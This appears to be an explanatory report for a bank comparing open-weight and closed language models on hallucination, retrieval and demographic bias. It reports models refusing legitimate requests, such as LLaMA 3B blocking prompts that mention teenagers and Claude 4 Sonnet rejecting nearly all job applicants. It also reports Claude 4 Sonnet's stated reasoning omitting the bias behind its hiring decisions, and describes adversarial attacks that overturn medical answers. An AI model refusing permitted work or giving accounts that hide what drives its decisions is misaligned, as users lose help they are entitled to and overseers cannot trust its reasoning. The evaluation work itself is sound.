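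The best scores have risen quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8, and only three models got more questions right than wrong. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 48, and Fable 5.2 reached 67 a few weeks later. The October revision replaced some questions, which lowered scores by 2 points on average, so an easier test doesn't explain the improvement.

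For a domain assistant, the breakdown by subject is more useful than the overall score. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Those models are old, but the leading model probably still varies by subject.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a sample of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. The public sample was new in October and no model could have trained on it yet, so this shows that the two sets are equally hard, not that models are free of contamination. A bank can therefore run the public questions on its own copy of an open-weight model, at the precision it plans to serve, and see whether the result resembles the published score. That check will become less reliable as newer models train on the sample.

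### Invented references

AA-Omniscience needs a reference answer for every question. Researchers can avoid this by checking whether the things a model names exist, such as academic papers and software packages.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three scholarly databases. Each citation got a score out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. Any score below 80 counted as a hallucination. The five open-weight models hallucinated 41.3% of their citations and the five closed models 42.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both closed.

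The one-point difference depends on the averaging method. Naser pooled all the citations in each group, which gave more weight to models that wrote more citations. The two best closed models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, wrote about 3,400 each, while the others wrote between 6,800 and 9,000. If each model counts equally, the closed group averages 37.1% and the open-weight group 41.5%, which reverses the order.

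The rates are also probably much too high. Citations that scored between 65 and 79 made up 58% of the supposed hallucinations. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these and found that 71 were real papers. Counting all citations in that range as real cuts the overall rate from about 42% to 17%. Both groups then average about 17% when each model counts equally, so the conclusion that access makes little difference still holds.

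The subject made far more difference than access. The strict rate was 27% in artificial intelligence and 50% in structural engineering, presumably because models have seen much more text about AI. Every model also did worse when asked for recent work than for classic work. Naser gives rates of 74% for recent work and 55% for classic work, but both are higher than the overall rate of 42%, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

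None of the closed models in this audit was its company's strongest, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models, but they are still relevant to a bank considering a cheap closed model. When Naser put the same topics to the models without requesting references, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. This suggests an easy precaution, which is to tell the bank's assistant to cite only passages that the search returned.

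### Invented software packages

Programmers often install software packages that a model recommends. If the model makes up a package, an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it.

Spracklen and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models and found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models, collected 199,840 replies and checked the package names against the live registries. Only one of the five, DeepSeek V3.2, has open weights.

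| Model | Invented share of packages named | Replies with an invented package | Same, leaving out refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst in the first column and best in the second. It refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and a reply without code can't contain an invented package. The third column, calculated from Churilov's figures, excludes those replies, and there GPT-5.4-mini drops to third place and DeepSeek V3.2 moves up to second. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort to save money, which may have caused some of the refusals.

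Each column is valid for a different use. A firm that installs every package automatically needs the share of packages named, since each package is a risk. A programmer who wants working code cares about the replies that contain it and about the refusals.

Churilov concludes that the gap between the strongest open-weight and closed models has disappeared. DeepSeek V3.2's result supports this, but one model is weak evidence for a whole class, and DeepSeek's service may have switched to a newer version around the time of the test. Churilov also warns that smaller open-weight models may still do as badly as those of 2024. A bank with limited hardware would use these smaller models.

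Checking the answers was hard, as it was in the citation audit. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. These were too high, partly because the checks used outdated package lists and counted correct code as an error when a package's name differed from the name programmers use for it in code. Fixing these problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A bank that checks replies against a list of its own fees will probably have similar problems if the list is out of date or a fee has two names.

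Comparing several models' answers to the same question worked well for catching invented citations. Only 16.5% of the titles that just one model produced were real, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models produced. This method would work less well for packages, because models that learned from the same web pages can make the same mistake. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, which account for 42% of all the invented mentions.

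Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in three of these tests. It had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, below 30%, when that test launched. It was the worst of ten models at citations under Naser's strict threshold, and the best of five on the package test. A prompt that asks for a list of references pushes a model to fill the list, whereas a factual question leaves more room to answer "I don't know". That might explain part of the difference, but nobody has tested it. Because rankings change from test to test, a bank can't rely on one leaderboard to find the model that hallucinates least.

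### How retrieval changes accuracy

The most direct evidence on retrieval comes from medicine. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions of the kind American cardiologists use to prepare for their board exam. Each model answered once without retrieval and once with a search of 123 guidelines and textbook documents.

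| Model | Access | From memory | With retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open-weight | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 |

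All 14 models improved with retrieval, nine of them by more than chance would explain. The weakest gained the most, so the differences between models shrank. DeepSeek R1's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 10 points to 2, and its lead over Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62 to 31. Llama had often picked option A regardless of the question, and retrieval stopped this.

The models in this study are two generations old or more, so their ranking doesn't show which one to buy now. The gap between models probably still narrows, because a model gains little from a textbook that was in its training data. This effect should be even stronger for a bank, because cardiology guidelines are likely to be in every large model's training data, but a bank's current repayment charges probably aren't.

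The multiple-choice questions gave the models no way to abstain, invent a fee or cite the wrong passage, so the scores don't measure how often they would. The models also wrote their own search terms from the questions, so part of each gain may come from better searching rather than better reading. Retrieval can change which requests a model refuses, and exam questions wouldn't reveal that.

Early studies in law showed that models can still hallucinate when they search a database. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on specific questions about American court cases. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them and the open-weight Llama 2 on 88%. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) then tested commercial legal research tools that search a database of real cases. They hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without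 a legal database.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The second kind may be worse for a lawyer, because a genuine citation makes the answer look checked. Ask Practical Law AI, one of the tools with a hallucination rate of about 17%, also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which makes that rate look less impressive.

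### Current tests with documents

Newer tests of work with documents are stricter. Harvey LAB-AA, a test built on data from the legal software company Harvey, has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In the current version, which Artificial Analysis built with Harvey, graders check each piece of work against the task's source documents. A memo that meets every other requirement but contains one material hallucination gets no credit, which is close to how a law firm would treat it.

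GDP.pdf has 100 tasks in ten fields, each based on a long professional document, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion. In October the best model, Muse Wonder Full, passed 33% of them. The figure is low partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. A model that met each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 35% of tasks. Even so, the result is evidence that a strong model can make mistakes when given the right document.

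𝜏³-Banking, the banking test that dropped out of the Intelligence Index, is closest to the imaginary bank's problem. It has agents search a large collection of unstructured documents and carry out several steps to resolve a customer's request. That makes it a test of the whole job, so a low score could come from a bad search, a misread passage or a wrong action. The bank would have to look at individual failures to find out which.

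The choice of host also affects tests with documents. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 hosted copies of open-weight models scored lower than the firm's own copies by more than chance would explain. A third of the score comes from questions about texts of around 100,000 tokens, where a host's cost-cutting may especially reduce accuracy.

### Separating bad searches from bad reading

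When an assistant with retrieval gives a wrong answer, either the search missed the right passage or the model misused it. The bank can find out which by running its questions three times. In the first run, staff paste the right passage into the prompt. In the second, the real search supplies the passages. The third uses a collection without the right passage. Suppose the results are as follows.

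| Run | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage pasted in: correct answers | 93% | 97% |
| Real search: correct answers | 81% | 86% |
| Right passage removed: invented answers | 22% | 9% |

When given the right passage, the models are 4 points apart. With the imperfect search, the open-weight model loses 12 points and the closed one loses 11. The bank would gain more by improving its search than by changing the model, and better search would help either model.

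The last row shows a bigger difference between the models, but how much it matters depends on how often customers ask something the documents don't cover. If one question in ten is like that, the open-weight model will invent about 2.2 answers per hundred questions and the closed one 0.9. The bank could try instructing the model more firmly to abstain, and then repeat all three runs, because this may also make it abstain when the documents contain the answer.

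Graders should mark each statement in a reply as well as the reply as a whole. If a reply gives the right charge and then adds a false fee, a single mark can't show that it is half right. But the error rate per statement favours models that write long replies, because adding nine harmless true statements to one invented fee brings the rate down to 10%. The bank should also report the share of replies with at least one false or unsupported statement, as Churilov did for packages.

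The marks should also separate serious errors from trivial ones. Every formula so far counts one wrong answer whether the assistant invents a £295 fee or gets the branch's closing time wrong by half an hour.

### Dangerous answers behind similar averages

*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without retrieval on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital, running each case three times per model. Two emergency physicians, who didn't know which model had written which reply, scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5. A reply counted as dangerous if it scored 2 or lower on any of the three, for example because the treatment could kill the patient.

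| Model | Access | Mean score out of 15 | Dangerous replies, of 162 | Cases dangerous in one or two runs | Cases dangerous in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 13.9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 13.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 13.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 12.9 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 12.7 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 11.5 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

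Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 have nearly the same mean score, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 5 dangerous replies and GPT-5.1 gave 12, a difference that chance could explain. There is firmer evidence that the two models with the best mean scores in this study, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1, were also the safest. Together they gave dangerous replies 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the other four models. Among those four, the mean score was a poor guide to how often a model gave dangerous replies.

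GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 gave almost the same number of dangerous replies, but DeepSeek V3.1's were concentrated in fewer cases. GPT-5.1 gave one dangerous reply in each of 12 cases and handled those cases safely in the other two runs. DeepSeek V3.1's dangerous replies came from five cases, two of which it got dangerously wrong in all three runs. A hospital might deal with a repeated failure by sending that kind of case straight to a doctor, but it can't do this with errors that appear in one run out of three and aren't limited to a particular kind of case.

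Erratic errors are also easy to miss. A tester who put each case to GPT-5.1 once would expect to see about four of its 12 dangerous cases and would record the other eight as safe. Across all six models, 34 combinations of model and case went dangerously wrong at least once, and 31 of them did so in only one or two of the three runs. The bank should ask high-stakes questions, such as those about missed payments, several times each and record the worst reply as well as the average.

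The physicians' total scores for a single reply could differ by up to about 3.6 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models. Averaging over 162 replies removes much of this variation, but whether a particular reply was judged dangerous may depend on who scored it.

### What access to the weights predicts

Whether a model's weights are open doesn't predict whether it will give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both have open weights, but their hallucination rates in June were 66 points apart. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are both closed, and their rates differ by about 53 points. In the emergency cases, one of the two related DeepSeek models gave 2 dangerous replies and the other gave 11. The open-weight models in those cases gave dangerous replies 4.0% of the time and the closed models 4.8%, which is no real difference. How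 a developer trains a model probably matters much more than whether it publishes the weights.

Whether a model is open or proprietary is a better guide to how much it knows than to how often it hallucinates, mainly because of model size. The Decoder reported at the launch of AA-Omniscience that accuracy rises strongly with size but the hallucination rate does not. The citation audit fits the link between size and accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick invented fewer references than the smaller Scout, and GPT-5-mini invented fewer than GPT-5-nano. There are exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which invented fewer packages than the larger Sonnet 4.6.

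Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, currently has the best factual recall. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is also limited in the size of model it can use, which it wouldn't be with a rented service. When no document answers a question, a small open-weight model is likely to recall fewer facts than a larger rented one, and the bank can't assume that it will indicate when it lacks the answer.

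Retrieval makes up for some of the missing knowledge, but how much is hard to predict because reading a passage well also takes ability. Even with the cardiology textbooks to search, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27 points below GPT-4o, while Mistral Large 2, a much larger open-weight model, scored 7 points below.

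## Measuring demographic bias

Paired tests for discrimination are much older than language models. To test whether an estate agent steers buyers towards different areas because of their race, investigators send two buyers of different races but similar means and needs, and compare the homes the agent recommends. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), a study of housing searches with AI, also cites a 2004 experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, which showed that employers treat the same résumé differently depending on the race its name suggests.

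A bank can test its assistant the same way, and more cheaply. It can send the same message under two different names a thousand times, without the differences in manner or dress that can arise between human testers.

### Running the test

The bank first chooses a yes-or-no question for markers to answer about each reply. The question should concern something that matters to the customer. It could be whether the reply to the early-repayment question mentions that the charge falls to 3% next year, or whether the assistant offers a payment plan to a customer who has missed a payment. Rating how helpful the reply sounds works less well, because markers will disagree about it.

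The bank then writes a set of realistic messages and makes two versions of each that differ only in the demographic detail, which is usually a name. A name can suggest sex, ethnicity and religion at once, so if the assistant responds differently to "Fatima Hussain" and "Emily Clarke", the bank can't tell whether ethnicity or religion caused the difference. Using many names for each group at least keeps the result from depending on any single name. The bank can also vary details that correlate with ethnicity, such as a postcode, because its assistant will often see those.

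A version of the prompt with no name isn't a neutral baseline. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* cites a 2024 audit in which GPT-4's default housing recommendations most resembled the ones it gave to White customers.

Next, the bank sends each version several times, each in a new conversation, and mixes the order so that a change in the service can't affect one group more than the other. Markers who can't see the names then record the decision in every reply, and the bank compares the decisions for the two groups.

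### Flip rates

The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the decision changes:

flip rate = pairs with different outcomes ÷ all pairs

Suppose 8% of answers flip when the bank changes the name, and 6% flip when it runs the same prompt twice. The bank can then attribute only about 2 percentage points of the apparent bias to the name.

A 2-point gap between the different-name and same-name disagreement rates can mean that the name affects replies to more than 2% of questions. For any one question, let p be the chance that Emily gets the favourable reply and q the chance that Fatima does. Two replies to different names disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two replies to the same name disagree, averaged over the two names, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The first probability exceeds the second by (p − q)².

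If the name fully determines the outcome, p − q is 1, and 2% of questions are enough to produce the 2 points. If the name moves the chance from 75% to 25%, each such question contributes only 0.25, so it takes 8% of questions to produce the same figure. The bank can tell these cases apart only by repeating each question often enough to estimate p and q separately.

Identical repeats are a poor control for a model that runs at temperature zero on the bank's own machines, because its answers may never vary across repeats but could still flip when an irrelevant word changes. A better control for such a model is a pair of names from the same group, such as Emily Clarke and Sarah Clarke. If 5% of those pairs flip, the bank should subtract 5 percentage points from the flip rate for pairs of names from different groups.

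The flip rate also doesn't show which name the model favours. Among 1,000 pairs with 80 flips, 40 might favour Emily and 40 Fatima, and then neither does worse on average. If 60 favour Emily and 20 favour Fatima, Fatima's rate of favourable answers is 4 percentage points lower. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, ignores the pairs that agree and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven among the rest.

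### The ratio between groups

The other common measure compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome:

ratio = favourable rate of the worse-off group ÷ favourable rate of the better-off group

If the assistant offers a payment plan to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, the ratio is 0.76. This is below 0.8, the "four-fifths" rule of thumb used in US employment practice to spot hiring procedures that may disadvantage a group. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers and federal agencies have used for nearly 50 years (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026). The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has since concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. A bank can still use 0.8 as a warning threshold, but its legal duties on discrimination come from elsewhere.

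The ratio is easy to distort, even by accident. If the bank counts customers who didn't get a plan, the rates are 50% and 62%, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.81, just above the threshold. The same 12-point gap gives 0.87 when the rates are 95% and 83%. The bank should therefore publish both rates alongside the ratio and decide in advance which outcome counts as favourable.

### Refusals can hide bias or create it

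Refusals distort the figures when they fall more heavily on one group and the tester leaves them out.

| | Emily's group | Fatima's group |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals | 10 | 30 |
| Favourable replies | 45 | 35 |
| Favourable share of answered requests | 50% | 50% |
| Favourable share of all requests | 45% | 35% |

These invented figures show equality among answered requests, but the ratio falls to 0.78 when all requests are counted. The bank should count refusals as outcomes and also report them separately, since refusals and bad answers need different fixes.

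*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in eight models. The open-weight LLaMA 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts on a test about recognising stress in text messages. It blocked legitimate prompts when details such as "minor" or "teenager" appeared, so young people would have got less help. Because an empty reply counted as a failure, the model's fairness score on that test was only 0.20 out of 1. The score is a reasonable measure of what users would get, but it doesn't show whether the model's assessments were biased when it did answer.

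Refusal rates also vary with the group a request is about, not just the group the user belongs to. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for hateful or demeaning requests and filled each with 41 groups in turn, for a total of 32,800 prompts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B all refused requests targeting Jewish or Muslim people more often than those targeting Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, and Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least protected.

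Only GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. Gemini, which is also closed, gave transgender people more protection than men or women, as did Llama, which has open weights. The uneven protection therefore depends more on the model and the group than on whether the weights are open.

Ideally a model would refuse all of these requests, so uneven refusals are a safety failure for the less protected groups. In a bank, refusing harmless requests may matter more. For example, a model or filter that reacts strongly to the word "Muslim" might refuse an ordinary question about mortgages that comply with Islamic law. The bank should include such questions in its test, since swapping names alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

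### Why stereotype quizzes predict so little

Many published bias scores come from quizzes. The best known, BBQ, describes a scene, such as two people leaving a maths exam, and asks which of them did badly. The description gives too little information to tell, so the right answer is to say so, and a model that names the person from the stereotyped group loses marks.

A model can learn to give that answer without changing how it behaves elsewhere. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Giskard demonstrated this on 17 open-weight and closed models. They asked each model for short stories in English, French and Spanish about a character with one fixed trait, such as a job in engineering, and let the model choose the other traits. They then measured which traits tended to appear together.

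They measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). If 80 of 100 engineers in a model's stories were men and only 20 of 100 nurses were, V would be 0.6. Every model produced significant associations. Some reflected ordinary facts, such as teenagers having only a basic education, but manual workers were also consistently male.

Le Jeune and colleagues then described each model's patterns back to it and asked whether they were harmful stereotypes. Models often said yes for gender, religion and profession, but mostly accepted their patterns for disability and immigration status. They were apparently better at recognising a stereotype in a question than at avoiding it in a story. The researchers don't report a difference in bias between open-weight and closed models.

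Writing stories is also different from banking, so a high V doesn't prove that a model would withhold a payment plan. *HALF* provides more direct evidence against quizzes, because Mekky and colleagues ran BBQ alongside tests of practical tasks. GPT-4.1 had the second-best BBQ score of the eight models, 0.60, but scored 0.10 on a mental-health task and 0.36 on medical questions with varied patient details. The closed o4-mini scored slightly lower on BBQ, 0.55, but much higher on those two tasks, 0.78 and 0.76, so a hospital that chose between them by BBQ would have picked the model that did worse on both.

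### Hiring decisions

A bias test can miss bias if its prompts are too simple, even when it tests the right decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signals of race or sex. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With the simple prompts, the four open-weight models favoured one race over the other by less than 2 points.

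The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all closed, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. In every model that became biased, the bias favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference in the closed models.

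Asking the closed models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. A bank can't predict from these results which sentence in its own instructions will create a gap. It has to run the paired test with the full prompt it will use for customers' questions, including the retrieved documents, and repeat the test whenever that prompt changes.

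Reading a model's reasoning cannot replace paired testing for demographic bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's demographic details changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Each rejection looked sensible by itself, and the bias was visible only in comparison with the decision on the paired résumé.

These results are from 2025, and all the models have successors. They are still some of the best evidence comparing open-weight and closed models under similar conditions. Both kinds failed in the same direction and by broadly similar amounts.

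### Mortgage decisions

The closest recent work to the imaginary bank is a mortgage audit from November 2026. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open-weight models real American applications that lenders had denied in 2023. Each application came from an area with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The study created 8,373 pairs by matching each application with a copy that kept the applicant's finances the same but replaced the area's figures with those of a mostly White area in the same city with a similar average income.

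The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents in the area but not the applicant's race. Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often in most combinations of state and group. The table gives one example for each model, with the ratio calculated from approvals.

| Model | Group and state | Denied, minority area | Denied, White area | Ratio of approvals |
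|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 54.7% | 34.0% | 0.69 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Hispanic, New York | 50.4% | 37.3% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Black, New York | 68.7% | 62.5% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | Black, Illinois | 49.8% | 47.5% | 0.96 |

Qwen2.5-7B clears the four-fifths mark here, even though its gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The mark tests the size of the gap, and a bank with thousands of pairs can detect unfairness while the ratio is still well above 0.8.

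Mistral-7B looks nearly fair in this table, but its reasons for denial differed by area. When it denied both the Hispanic-area and White-area versions of a New York application, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the White-area versions. An applicant given "Other" as a reason doesn't know what to fix or dispute. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model further trained on financial text, cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. An audit that recorded only approvals would have missed both problems.

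Several features of the design may have exaggerated the gaps. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little information besides the neighbourhood. The pairs differed slightly in average local income as well as in ethnic make-up. Agarwal and colleagues also used one chat format for all four models instead of the format each was trained on. They tested only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the audit can't show whether a closed model would do better. But they cite earlier work that found racial disparities in the closed GPT-4 Turbo when the prompt stated the applicant's race.

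*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a more sensitive way to test mortgage decisions. The researchers limited the model to two replies, approve or deny, and recorded how much more probable one was than the other. This can reveal that a Black-sounding name makes approval less likely even when the decision stays the same. They also checked that approvals rose with credit scores, since a model that ignores credit scores isn't making a lending decision. The method requires the probabilities of the replies, which anyone with the weights can obtain but only some closed services provide.

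### Clinical decisions

In the largest of the clinical studies, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine open-weight and closed models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different patient identities. They collected more than 1.7 million outputs and found the same pattern in every model. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

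More medical care isn't always better, since an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient. A tester therefore can't always label one outcome "favourable". When the right treatment is known, the bank's medical equivalent should count both overtreatment and undertreatment.

Individual models can have quite different biases within a broad pattern like this. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models. Baichuan left ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote more than Qwen and Ernie did. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and assessed women as needing less pain medication. Switching models could remove one bias and introduce another.

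A paired design can also be too small to detect a difference. In *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models on 24 real cases from a Brazilian hospital, 12 of Chagas disease and 12 of visceral leishmaniasis, both parasitic infections. They asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses, using one prompt that told it to act as a male specialist and another that told it to act as a female one. The two prompts, written in Portuguese, differed by little more than a few word endings.

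| Model | Leishmaniasis, male / female prompt | Chagas disease, male / female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 / 11 of 12 | 12 / 12 of 12 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 9 / 10 | 5 / 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Meditron-70B | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 |

The models did better with the female prompt in six comparisons and never did worse, with differences of up to 16.7 points, but none was statistically significant. The sample was too small for almost any difference to reach significance. If we count only whether the right disease appeared in the list, at least six of the 12 cases would have to change in the same direction for an exact paired test to find a significant difference. Each model also answered each prompt only once, at settings that make its answers vary, so the study didn't measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated and can't subtract that rate from the differences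 between prompts.

The study varied the doctor the model was playing, not the patient, so it provides no evidence on whether women and men with the same symptoms would get the same diagnosis. Its clearest result is that GPT-4o was much more accurate than the other models on Chagas disease. Meditron-70B came last despite its extra medical training.

### Do closed models treat people more fairly?

*HALF* has the most detailed comparison of the two classes. Mekky and colleagues took 12 datasets from nine application areas and converted each result to a fairness score between 0 and 1. They then weighted the scores by how much harm bias could do:

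HALF score = 100 × sum of (weight × fairness score) ÷ sum of weights

Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chat have a weight of 1. The four closed models averaged 56.1, and the four open-weight models averaged 45.3.

Three of the open-weight models were small Llamas with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the 10.8-point gap is partly due to model size. The fourth, DeepSeek V3, scored 52.1, above GPT-4.1's 47.6 and below Claude 4 Sonnet's 60.7. One of the 12 datasets measures whether a misleading hint, such as a colleague's opinion, changes a medical answer, which isn't a test of demographic bias. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.08 on it. Without that dataset, DeepSeek V3's score rises to about 57.5, and the closed average is 55.5.

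The averages also hide large differences between areas. These are the mean fairness scores for seven of the datasets, multiplied by 100.

| Area | Four closed models | Four open-weight models | DeepSeek V3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 69 | 33 | 51 |
| Medical questions, varied patients | 64 | 36 | 62 |
| Translation | 65 | 36 | 57 |
| Stereotype quiz (BBQ) | 62 | 39 | 57 |
| Education | 44 | 55 | 68 |
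| News summaries | 41 | 61 | 64 |
| Legal judgments | 31 | 69 | 43 |

The closed models lead on fairness by 36 points in recruitment and trail by 38 in law. The legal result isn't a good reason to choose a small Llama model for legal work, because the Llamas scored only 12% to 25% on the legal task itself, compared with 46% to 60% for the closed models. A model that usually fails has little room to do worse for one group than for another. The bank should always read fairness scores alongside accuracy scores.

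The harm weights in *HALF* make little difference to the gap between the classes. Mekky and colleagues say that the gap would be 22.8 points without the weights, and conclude that the weights narrow it, but a plain average of their own 12 dataset scores gives a gap of about 9.5 points. The choice of areas in a benchmark matters much more, and *HALF* has no banking task.

Model size doesn't reliably predict fairness either. Mekky and colleagues single out medicine, law and mental health as the three highest-risk areas for the Llama models, and scores in these areas barely change between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse on translation than both smaller ones.

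### The health audit's worst cases

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much harsher audit, which used other language models to attack 15 models. The attackers could read a model's first answer and choose the change most likely to overturn it. The resulting figures are worst-case rates, and ordinary patients would see far fewer failures.

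To measure bias, the researchers asked 415 multiple-choice questions about patients, each five times before and after the attack. They counted a failure when the most common answer changed.

| Attack | Answers changed, average |
|---|---|
| One sentence that invites a reasoning error | 81.1% |
| Patient's emotional tone | 24.1% |
| Patient's identity | 24.0% |
| Patient's language or style of speech | 23.9% |

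The 24.0% is the relevant figure for demographic bias. The 81.1% has little to do with demographics, because the added sentence might report that a senior doctor prefers another treatment, or mention a recent bad outcome, and a careful human might reasonably take some of these into account. For the 24.0%, the attacker could choose whichever of 16 labels, such as "very low income patient" or "Black unhoused patient", seemed likely to do the most damage. The five repeats reduce random flips, but the test included no harmless change for comparison, so some of the 24 points may come from changing the text at all rather than from the demographic label.

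In Pan and colleagues' tests, at least one of the four attacks succeeded on more than 80% of questions for every model. Two Claude models resisted the attacks best, and the open-weight QwQ-32B and Gemma-3 resisted them worst. The paper doesn't give average bias rates for open-weight and closed models.

Proprietary models did prove more robust than open-source models in the audit. The researchers took medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly and let the attacker alter them for up to five rounds, for instance by adding irrelevant detail or reversing the question. Proprietary models failed on 86.7% of these questions and open-source models on 98%. The most robust model, the closed o4-mini, failed on 69%. On open-ended health cases, the researchers attacked only the six best models, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

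The audit tested hallucination with 131 prompts that had already made older GPT models hallucinate, and it added no further attack. Proprietary models hallucinated on 62.6% of the prompts and open-source models on 72.5%. The gap was wider for false medical facts, at 29% for proprietary models and 49% for open-source models. Hallucination rates varied more among individual open-weight models than between the two classes, ranging from 65.1% for MedGemma to 80.2% for QwQ-32B. The automatic grader agreed with the reference labels on 82% of a validation set, and the researchers adjusted the rates for its errors.

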